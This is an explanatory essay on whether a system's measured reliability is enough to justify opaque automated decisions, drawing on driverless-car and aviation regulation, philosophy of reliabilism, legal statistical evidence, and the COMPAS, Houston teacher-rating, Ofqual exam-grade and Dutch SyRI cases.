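Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires more than a good crash rate. Its safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is harder to meet than Waymo's benchmark, which includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A self-driving car must also be able to travel legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car that rarely crashed but often drove into closed lanes could fail this requirement. A company has to answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes, not to assign blame. The government plans to have the full system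 working in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It also takes a competent and careful driver as the standard, and defines that driver in numbers for some situations. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The automated system must avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided. Manufacturers also have to have their safety management audited and fit a device that records when the system was in control.

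In January 2026, a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation for automated driving, including cars with no driver. The text requires manufacturers to have a safety case, an audited safety management system, and a way to monitor their cars and report problems once they are on the road.

### Does good process make safe software?

There is surprisingly little evidence that it does. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that after twenty years engineers still weren't collecting this evidence. Nobody recorded, for example, how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false. Users of one major safety standard couldn't agree on what they could claim about a system's reliability after following it.

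The 1993 paper gives a formula for how little a good record proves. If a method has produced safe software in all n of its past uses, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will do so next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes in ten attempts this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short.

Defenders of DO-178 can reply that airliners have flown with such software for decades, and that investigators have rarely, if ever, blamed a fatal crash on code that departed from its requirements. That record is impressive, but pilots, backup systems, and designers who change little from one model to the next also contributed to it. Nobody has measured how much the standard contributed.

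Littlewood and Strigini offer a more careful defence. Good practice can't show that a program fails only once in a billion hours, but it can give engineers some reason to think that the program has no dangerous faults at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously. Suppose they are 99% sure of that, and tests show that even a faulty version would fail no more than once in 100,000 hours. The overall failure rate is then at most

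1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

This is a hundred times better than the tests alone could show, but it still misses the target for airliners by a factor of a hundred. It also holds only if someone can justify the 99%.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by relying less on the software. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that had to be safer than that needed separate protection as well.

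Driverless cars make process assurance easier to test, because they drive enough miles to compare a company's safety arguments with what happens on the road. Waymo put its cars back on freeways after a recall over construction zones, and within months three of them drove into another construction zone. Either Waymo's argument for returning to freeways was wrong about construction zones, or the company accepted more risk there than California would.

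## Is reliability enough? The arguments on both sides

Regulators look at how engineers build an autopilot because its failures are too rare to count. A breast screening programme can count its missed cancers within a couple of years. Several philosophers argue that an institution able to measure a system's reliability this well has no need to know how the system reaches its answers. For the triage program, the argument would go like this:

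1. The hospital can find out how reliable the program is without knowing how it works.
2. If the program has been reliable so far, it will be reliable for the next patient.
3. The hospital owes that patient a good chance of a correct decision, and nothing more.

If all three are true, the hospital may use the program without being able to explain its decisions. Few of the argument's defenders accept all three as they stand.

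### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that reliability can be enough in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to remove as much of a breast as they could, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers also gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements got lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

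London concludes that where scientists know little about causes, careful testing deserves more trust than an explanation. A hospital that chose a less accurate program because doctors could understand it would miss diseases that the better program would have caught. But he also argues that regulators should approve a program only for the task it was tested on, trials should compare it with existing care, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

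He applies this to the pneumonia models that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. In his view, the models were accurate, and the mistake would have been to use them for a decision nobody had tested them on. That seems right, but the researchers found the danger by reading a rule, which was quicker than testing the decision on patients and hurt nobody.

### Can a hospital know that a black box is reliable?

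Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the claim that it can, with a theory called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. People trust their eyesight in this way without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. An oncologist is justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, and they list four kinds of evidence for that:

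- Developers have checked the program's answers against known solutions and experimental data.
- Analysts have tested whether its results depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
- Its methods have a track record of successes and failures.
- Experts in the field have judged it and its results.

They doubt that a second program, built to explain the first, would add much. Suppose it produces a picture showing which parts of a mole led the first program to diagnose skin cancer. The doctor needs a reason to believe the picture, and the second program may be as hard to follow as the first. This is a good argument against relying on explaining programs alone, but it doesn't apply to models that people can read directly, such as the scorecard used to refuse Ruth.

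Expert judgement, one of the items on the list, can require knowledge of how a program works. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on an accuracy test, but it would still fail under computational reliabilism, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality. They can object only because they know what the program bases its ratings on. Similarly, to object to the triage program, they would have to know about the ward code, which is part of its mechanism. So the more a test of reliability depends on this kind of expertise, the less the hospital can ignore how the program works.

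Durán and Jongsma's main claim is that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but at one point they write that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find these two statements hard to reconcile.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán calls the theory externalist, meaning that what justifies a belief can lie outside anything the believer knows. In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour attacked such theories with an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power to sense distant events is completely reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or that such a power is even possible. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified, but BonJour thought it plainly wasn't, because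 as far as Norman could tell, it was no better than a hunch.

A hospital that has tested its program has more reason to trust it than Norman has to trust his clairvoyance. The hospital is like a clairvoyant who has recorded 1,000 hunches about where the president was, checked them, and found nearly all of them right. He would have good reason to trust his next hunch without any idea how he does it, because he has a record of his accuracy. A hospital that installs a reliable program without testing it has no such evidence, and neither does a patient who can't see the test results.

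### From the tested patients to the next one

Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a factory whose pollution causes severe cancers, so when one of their scans is unclear, the program uses the postcode and rightly diagnoses a serious case. Five years later the factory has closed, but the program still treats the postcode as a sign of serious cancer. If 70 of every 100 unclear scans from the area used to come from patients with serious cancers and only 20 do now, the program's errors have risen from 30 in every 100 to 80. The hospital may not notice, because a patient who has unnecessary surgery and stays well looks like a success.

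Véliz and colleagues say only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. A doctor who knew the program used postcodes could at least have raised the question when the factory closed.

They also point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many programs change as they take in new data, though the factory program went wrong without changing. A bigger difference is that human bodies are much alike, so doctors have reason to expect that a painkiller that works in Leeds will probably work in Lima. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect that what a neural network has learned from one hospital's forms will hold at another. Even aspirin's record was misleading for children. Parents had given it to feverish children for decades before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness that follows viral infections.

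In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem when it threatens a program's ability to cope with new cases or doctors' ability to make good decisions using the program.

### Accurate programs and worse decisions

The second of these worries is Buijsman's main argument against people who care only about results. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the decision using the program's output, so an accurate program doesn't guarantee accurate decisions.

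He describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a program that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Other people trust a program too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate program chose less well than those with a 75% accurate one. The better program seems to have made them careless, since they spent less time on each candidate.

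Explanations might help people decide when to follow a program, but the evidence is mixed. Showing people which facts most influenced the program's answer has usually made little difference. A few studies found that explanations designed for a particular task reduced misplaced trust because they made its answers easier to check. People who see the usual explanations are no better at predicting what the program will do next, so Buijsman suspects that these explanations fail because they don't produce real understanding. He may be right, but then the studies don't show that real understanding would help.

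He accepts that this objection to an opaque program disappears if the program still leads to better decisions once people are using it. A trial can settle whether it does, as the MASAI trial in Sweden did by testing radiologists and software together.

### What the hospital owes the patient

Buijsman's other objection is that the reliability argument assumes an outcome-based view of procedural justice, on which a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. He compares this with John Rawls's account of a criminal trial, in which lawyers, impartial judges and rules of evidence help courts convict the guilty and free the innocent. On this account, even a wrong verdict is justified because the court followed a procedure that usually works. The legal philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie reply that a court must let defendants speak even when nothing they say could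 change the verdict.

Buijsman admits none of the defenders of reliability puts the argument in these terms, and it fits some of them badly. Durán and Jongsma say that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but not acting on it. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put the baby's safety first, and the program's accuracy can't settle which of them is right.

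Maya Krishnan, who argued against requiring interpretable models in 2020, comes closer to the view that Buijsman attacks. As he summarises her paper, she considers three reasons for wanting explanations and finds that none of them requires one:

| Why someone might want an explanation | Krishnan's answer |
|---|---|
| To justify relying on the program | Its reliability is enough |
| To detect discrimination | Compare its results across groups |
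| To combine its answer with a person's own judgement | Find out which facts it considered |

Comparing results across groups won't show whether one applicant's ethnicity counted against her. The last answer looks weak given the experiments in which lists of influential facts made little difference.

All three reasons are also the decision-maker's. A person affected by the decision may want an explanation so that she can speak up for herself, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to an explanation on this basis. A more reliable program would leave fewer mistakes to correct, but it wouldn't enable anyone to speak up for herself.

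### Keeping the black box away from the decision

Buijsman proposes that institutions give opaque programs jobs in which a person can still explain the final decision without mentioning the program, rather than ban them. One program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which diagnoses to consider and which tests would narrow them down. The doctor then decides from the test results, which she understands. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and one program read each mammogram separately, and a woman went for further tests if either found something suspicious. At a health insurer, a program pays claims that score above a threshold and an employee examines all the others without its help, so every refusal comes from a person who can explain it.

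*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) also shifts the focus from explaining an algorithm after the fact to whether its use is justifiable.

The proposal works best where the program can only help people, such as by paying a claim quickly. Even there, the program might always send some customers to the slow queue, and the employee couldn't tell them why. The sepsis program also influences which tests the doctor orders. If it never suggests the test that would have revealed the infection, she can fully explain her decision from the results she has and still not know what she missed. The proposal does little for passengers in a driverless car, where the program controls the brakes without a person reviewing its decisions first.

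### Gatecrashers at the rodeo

Court cases are another way to test whether a probably correct result is all that people are owed. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid and 501 had climbed over the fence. Nobody gave out tickets or receipts. The organisers sue one spectator, John, knowing only that he was there. A civil claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, and the probability that John didn't pay is 50.1%. By that standard he should lose, yet most people think that would be unjust.

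The same evidence would work against every other spectator. If admission cost $10, the organisers lost $5,010. They could collect $10,000 by suing all 1,000 spectators, and $4,990 of it would come from people who had already paid. A court that cared only about the number of correct verdicts should still rule for the organisers in every case, because ruling against every spectator makes 499 mistakes and ruling for every spectator makes 501.

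The court could instead order each spectator to pay 50.1% of the price, or $5.01. The organisers would get back exactly what they lost, but 499 honest people would have paid for something they didn't do. Courts have occasionally divided damages in a similar way. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, to recover damages from its manufacturers according to market share, because many of the women couldn't find out which company had made the pills. That case differs from the spectators' because every company had sold the drug.

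A probability of 50.1% may be too close to call, but Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a case where the probability is 70%. A bus injures someone, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A court would accept her evidence. Now suppose there is no witness, but the company runs 70% of the buses in town. The probability is the same, yet courts are much less willing to hold the company liable, so the market share must lack something other than probability. Enoch and Fisher report that such questions come up in court more and more often, and that judges don't seem to treat them consistently.

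### What the statistics lack

Enoch and colleagues' diagnosis starts from sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would not have made it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the injury, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 70% of the buses. (With Cohen's exact numbers, one more paying spectator would have made it 500 out of 1,000, which is no longer more likely than not. With 700 gatecrashers, John would lose whether he had paid or not.)

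Sensitivity separates the two bus cases, but it is too strict as a general test of knowledge. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes a moment later that it is in the basement. He would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way, yet he still seems to know where it is.

It is also unclear why a court should care whether it has knowledge if ignoring good statistics means more wrong verdicts. Enoch and colleagues raised this difficulty themselves, and they recall in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that their 2012 paper offered only the beginning of an epistemological explanation. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also says that arguments about knowledge don't lead neatly to the conclusion that statistics should never be enough for liability.

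Their answer is based on incentives. Suppose 700 of 1,000 spectators climbed the fence and courts went by that statistic. John would lose in court whether or not he paid, so buying admission would cost him $10 and gain him nothing. If the court instead relies on a guard who is right about 70% of those who paid and 70% of those who didn't, climbing the fence raises John's chance of losing from 30% to 70%. If losing costs him more than $25, the extra risk costs him more than $10 on average, and he is better off paying.

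This gives courts a practical reason to prefer evidence that responds to what people do, but it doesn't fully account for John's complaint. Even if the rodeo had been a single event long ago and no future spectator would ever hear of the case, a verdict based on the crowd would still seem unfair to him.

Judith Jarvis Thomson had offered a different diagnosis in 1986. She thought evidence against a person must have the right sort of causal connection with what that person did. The witness says "Blue Bus" because a Blue Bus vehicle hit the victim, whereas the company's market share has no such connection with this accident. Thomson's account fits the feeling that a court should judge John and not the crowd around him, but "the right sort" is hard to define. A company that runs more buses causes more accidents, so its size has some causal relevance. And a witness who glimpsed a blur in the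 rain has a causal connection with the accident but may be less reliable than the market share.

### Are scores and scans bare statistics?

One of the models that Zech and colleagues considered used only the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It would give every patient at Mount Sinai the same 34.2% chance of pneumonia, whatever her lungs looked like, just as the rodeo statistic gives every spectator the same chance of being a gatecrasher. Such figures can be accurate for the group without depending on anything specific to the individual. A model that responds to haze in the lungs is more like the witness, because pneumonia causes the haze and a healthy patient usually wouldn't have it. Sensitivity and causal connection therefore give a reason to care about shortcuts even when they keep working.

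But the patient has less to complain about than John. Nobody has accused her of anything, and a good doctor considers how common a disease is. If the statistic leads to a further test, that test will examine her own lungs. Her complaint is much stronger if the doctor sends her home without that test because of the statistic.

Credit scores are a mixed case. Late payments and an unpaid loan can have the same cause, such as losing a job, and a scorecard that counts late payments gives customers a reason to pay on time. A surname initial, which customers can't change by being careful with money, resembles the market share on every diagnosis.

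Lenders also act on much lower probabilities than courts do. A lender that refuses everyone with a 20% risk of default turns away four people who would have repaid for every one who would not. Most people tolerate this because a refusal rests only on a prediction, the lender is risking its own money, and the applicant can try elsewhere. The same score would be far harder to defend as proof of wrongdoing. A benefits office that stopped a woman's payments because 51% of claimants with her profile had cheated would be in the same position as the rodeo's organisers.

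### Do critics ask more of machines than of people?

A critic who rejects bare statistics may still be asking too much of machines. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people overrate how transparent human decisions are. A judge may decide which result seems fair and then look for precedents to support it. Institutions accept the reasons people give without asking what went on in their brains.

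Zerilli and colleagues want the same standard for machines. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three levels of explanation for behaviour. We can say that a chess computer moved its queen because it "wanted" to protect a rook, because its code specified the move, or because currents flowed through its circuits. Human decision-makers have to explain themselves only in terms of beliefs and aims, and an insurer's program could do something similar by reporting that a driver's inexperience and night-time trips raised her estimated risk. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to this kind of explanation, but they object to rules requiring access to a machine's inner workings, especially if those rules would keep out more accurate programs.

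As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argued, it is fairer to compare a machine with an institution's safeguards than with one official's mind. But their argument is about the safeguards around a decision, so Zerilli and colleagues could accept it and still say that nobody needs to inspect the network itself.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh answered them in 2022 with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers most needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the plane's software pushed the nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high leaves that out. Engineers can often explain a program's decision by how the program is built and change it to prevent the next mistake, which nobody can yet do with a human brain. Because engineers also choose the program's design, Günther and Kasirzadeh think engineers should meet a higher standard.

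This argument is convincing for accident investigators but applies less to a refused borrower, who can't redesign anything. The Boeing software also wasn't a black box, since its engineers could read every line. And investigators do look for causes beyond a human pilot's stated reasons when they can, such as by testing for alcohol or asking how long he had slept.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is that some networks have nothing that corresponds to a reason. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a quantity such as

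x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No belief about dogs matches this, so any reason in ordinary words would be at best an approximation. If they are right, some machines can't meet even the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose. Günther and Kasirzadeh would fall back on explaining the network's design, but knowing how many layers it has won't tell a patient why it flagged her scan.

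In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that their hidden processes are more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and work much the same way in everyone, so people have learned what mistakes to expect from one another. Machine-learning systems vary with their data and instructions, change quickly, and may discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Hill would be just as wary of a new and unpredictable kind of human, so he sees no double standard. The COVID-19 detectors support his argument, because no doctor would diagnose the disease from a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray. The argument is weaker for a system that has behaved predictably for years.

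People are also less uniform than he suggests. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Rulings on similar cases matched about 76% of the time when the same magistrate made them, but only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance, when different magistrates did.

Simple formulas could predict most decisions by most of the magistrates, but between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions didn't fit any good formula. The researchers checked the hearing records for a sample of these, and every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database didn't contain. A program using the same database would have missed all of this, and even a perfect explanation of its reasoning wouldn't have helped unless the defendant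 could also tell someone what was missing.

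## When institutions went on to demand more than results

Courts and governments had to decide real cases while philosophers disagreed about whether reliability is enough. Four public decisions between 2016 and 2020 concerned a risk score used in sentencing, secret ratings of teachers, calculated exam grades, and a system for detecting welfare fraud. Only the exam regulator claimed anything close to outcome parity. The other three cases show what people demand of a system with uncertain results, which may differ from what they would demand of one with proven results.

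### A sentencing score with warnings attached

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates an offender's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the offender with a large group of others. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. His sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

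The evidence for COMPAS's accuracy was mixed, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The state cited a summary of studies that put its predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73, apparently measured by AUC. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A second California study in 2010 was more favourable, except about violent crime. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin.

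Loomis argued that he couldn't test the score because its maker kept the weights secret, that he was being judged by group data, and that the score took his gender into account. On July 13, 2016, the court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers about his criminal history in the COMPAS report, and that a judge who also weighed other factors was still sentencing him as an individual. It accepted the use of gender because this made the scores more accurate.

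But the court restricted how judges could use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score must also carry five warnings:

- The maker has kept the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the scores may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often.
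- Nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring.
- Its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the result. The judge had mentioned the score when he ruled out probation, which is close to using it to decide whether to send the defendant to prison. The court upheld the sentence because of his later statement, which nobody can check, that he would have imposed the same one without the score.

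Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet they refused to accept a brief from the company that made it.

### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district began rating teachers by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with its EVAAS program and kept the details secret, even from the district. It divided each teacher's score by its standard error, and any result below −2 received the lowest rating. A teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference was meaningless. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

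The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). The district defended the scores by pointing to academic support for the method and to the 42 states that used some measure of student performance in evaluations.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on May 4, 2017 that the union could proceed with its main claim, that teachers had no fair chance to challenge their scores. According to the ruling, the district didn't audit the scores, and even the union's expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, couldn't reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost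 their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were destroyed.

The same court dismissed the claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to use, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Houston could therefore judge its teachers by a weak measure, but not by one they could not verify. The district would have to change its policy, though SAS would not have to reveal its secrets.

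The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to the AFT, a national teachers' union. Ravitch (2017), in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, reposted a statement that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020, England cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and the government wanted grades to follow a similar pattern to other years. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject. A levels are the exams that decide university places, and the teachers' estimates would have raised the share awarded the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Ofqual, the exam regulator, thought this implausible, as its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project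 qualifications* (2020) explains.

Ofqual's model predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. Teachers' rankings of their students then determined who got which grade. Suppose the model predicted no A*s, two As and five Bs for a class of 20. The student ranked third would get a B even if her work deserved an A. For small classes, where the statistics were unreliable, the model gave more weight to teachers' estimates.

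In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the model was right to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A levels. The regulator called this broadly comparable to the consistency of human marking. But "within one grade" is a generous measure, because it counts a student who deserved an A and got a B as a success. George Constantinides, an engineering professor at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that the tests also overstated the model's accuracy. Ofqual had ranked the 2019 students by their actual marks, but it had no such marks for the 2020 students.

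Students received their A-level results on August 13. Many had lower grades than their teachers had estimated, and some protested in the streets, objecting that their schools' past results had held them back. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that the model had adjusted grades by similar amounts for richer and poorer students. That finding addresses unfairness between these groups, but the model could still lower a strong student's grade because of their school's weak record.

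On August 17 the authorities backed down, although no court had ruled against the model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student would get the teacher's estimate or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Overall results would therefore be at least as high as the teachers' estimates, which Ofqual had called implausible, so the government had abandoned the outcome it had asked the model to protect.

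### The Dutch fraud system

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records from bodies such as municipalities and the tax office to flag people for possible fraud. It could draw on 17 categories of data. The model gave points for each sign of risk and flagged cases that scored above a cutoff, and officials then reviewed those cases. The government kept the signs secret so that people couldn't adjust their behaviour. It said inspectors had validated the model but gave the judges no way to verify this.

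Civil rights groups sued the Dutch government over SyRI in 2018, and a trade union joined them. The government didn't have to tell people that the system had flagged them, and had used it only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. On February 5, 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

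The claimants had also argued that SyRI didn't catch fraud, but the court replied that the government didn't have to prove in advance that the system was effective. The court didn't ban risk profiles or order the government to publish the model. It suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for secrecy, but criticised the lack of an independent review before each project. Like the Houston court, it was stricter about whether anyone could check the process than about results.

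### The fields side by side

The table adds these cases to the earlier ones. In the last four rows, "accepted" means only that an institution put the system into use.

| Field | Results accepted | More demanded | Trigger | Demand | Later relaxed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | From 1958 | 1970s | Discrimination against women | Specific reasons, no forbidden grounds | Partly, in 2025 and 2026 |
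| Breast screening software | 1998 | From 2007 | Studies found no clear benefit | Trials of doctors using the software | Partly: one EU product can clear scans alone |
| Chess engines | By 1997 | Never, of the engine | None | Players at the board must find their own moves | Yes, in correspondence chess |
| Long computer proofs | 1976 | From 1998 | Referees couldn't certify a proof | A formal proof | Yes: people need not read every line |
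| STOC papers | Until the 2027 rules | 2026 | Authors who couldn't explain AI's work | A video explanation by an author | No |
| Autopilots and flight software | Never on results alone | From the start | Failures too rare to count | Failure analysis, controlled development | No |
| Driverless cars | On city streets | November 2026, on freeways | Cars drove into a closed lane | Evidence about particular hazards | Not yet |
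| Sentencing scores | 2012 | 2016 | A defendant's appeal | Warnings, independent reasons | The court allowed for it |
| Teacher ratings | 2011 | 2014 to 2017 | Threat of dismissal | A way to verify scores | No, the district stopped using them for dismissals |
| Exam grades | August 13, 2020 | Within days | Lowered grades and protests | Teachers' own estimates | No, the model was dropped |
| Dutch fraud detection | 2014 | 2018 to 2020 | A lawsuit by civil rights groups | A verifiable model or other safeguards | No, the law lost its force |

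### Five explanations

Institutions may demand more when a bad decision harms an identifiable person. This fits credit, sentencing, teaching, exams and welfare, but not aviation, STOC or breast screening. Flight software faces some of the heaviest demands in the table, though nobody knows in advance which passengers a faulty autopilot will kill. STOC's rules aren't meant to protect someone who has been judged. In breast screening, a missed cancer harms an identifiable woman, yet institutions don't demand reasons. This may be because refused borrowers and dismissed teachers get a letter telling them of the decision, while women with missed cancers don't.

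Whether people can check the answer soon may explain some of these cases, but not all. It fits the exam grades, since Ofqual wrote of students who thought they would have done better in a real exam, "We will never know." It also fits autopilots, as well as chess engines, which people can test by playing. It doesn't fit formal proofs, because a computer can check one in minutes and STOC still wants an author to explain the work. Nor does it fit the Dutch fraud flags, which investigators could check by looking into the case. Lenders never learned whether the people they refused would have repaid, yet they used scorecards for more than a decade before Congress acted.

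Another possible explanation is that the machine's *grounds looked irrelevant or forbidden*, but this fits only some of the cases. Sex discrimination led to the credit law, and students resented being graded on their school's history. Yet the Wisconsin court accepted gender as a factor in COMPAS. Houston scored teachers on their students' progress, which is clearly relevant to teaching, and the Dutch judges objected because they couldn't tell what the grounds were. Regulators have also kept clearing X-ray software since researchers showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from X-rays.

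*A visible failure* explains the sudden reversals over exam grades and driverless cars on freeways. It doesn't explain Houston, where teachers sued over a policy rather than one disaster, or breast screening, where the evidence was averages from over a million mammograms. And the US regulator let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, even though that failure was highly visible.

Press coverage also came too late to explain Loomis's challenge. ProPublica published its investigation in May 2016, the month after the lawyers had argued the case. It reported that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones, a finding the company disputed. The court cited the investigation in its ruling, so the reporting may have influenced the warnings.

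*Someone with the power to sue or regulate* appears in most rows, but legal power seems to explain how people enforce a demand better than why they make it. Students defeated the exam model without a ruling, and mathematicians and conference organisers set their own rules. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, found that organisations had dropped most of them by choice. When courts or governments forced the decision, it took years. Lawyers for people on Medicaid in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, plus over $40,000 on experts, to get a settlement.

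Each explanation fails in at least two fields. They may work better together, but with so few cases it would be easy to find a combination that fits by luck.

### Different demands for different problems

The word "process" covers several demands, and a system can meet one without meeting the others. US lenders must give reasons. Houston's teachers already had a reason, low student progress, and needed the data to test it. The demand in breast screening was for better outcome evidence, while in aviation it is for controlled development and at STOC it is for human understanding. Justice Abrahamson also wanted some understanding, since she would have required judges to explain a risk tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

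In a parallel state case about teacher scores, a court made a different demand of the same kind of system than the court in the Houston case did. According to the National Education Policy Center, it barred any consequences for teachers until the state could prove that its system was reliable, valid and fair. Such evidence about outcomes would have done little for Houston's teachers, who still could not have caught a data-entry mistake in their own scores.

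The demands follow a rough pattern. People who have lost something want reasons or a way to check them. When disasters are too rare to count, regulators ask how engineers built the system. Researchers ask for better counts when mistakes can be counted. People who hope to learn from an answer want someone to understand it. England's students are an exception, because they wanted a decision by somebody who knew them, or perhaps just the higher grade.

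### Demands that shrank

The Wisconsin court expected its warnings to change. If the state validated COMPAS on its own population, for example, judges could drop the warning that this had not been done or replace it with the results. Judges may also rely on scores less than the court feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on sentencing and pretrial decisions.

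Elsewhere, institutions have demanded less because evidence and checks improved. The Swedish trial gave hospitals grounds to use one radiologist instead of two on most mammograms, and with formal proofs, referees did not have to follow every line.

In credit law, by contrast, the US regulator removed the effects test in 2026 based on a new reading of the statute, not on evidence that scorecards had become fairer. Weaker requirements therefore don't prove that a system is more trustworthy.

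### Why the table proves little

The table contains only eleven cases, and they are there because people argued about them. A system that worked or failed without attracting attention is unlikely to have produced a famous ruling. The cases also influenced one another. The Houston court cited Loomis's case, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising a Guardian article, describes how the exam protests added to a trend of British councils giving up algorithms in welfare decisions.

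Politics and cost could explain several outcomes. The British government faced angry families, and some organisations that gave up their algorithms had found that the tools saved little time. Houston said it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, a year before the ruling, so the ruling can't fully explain that outcome.

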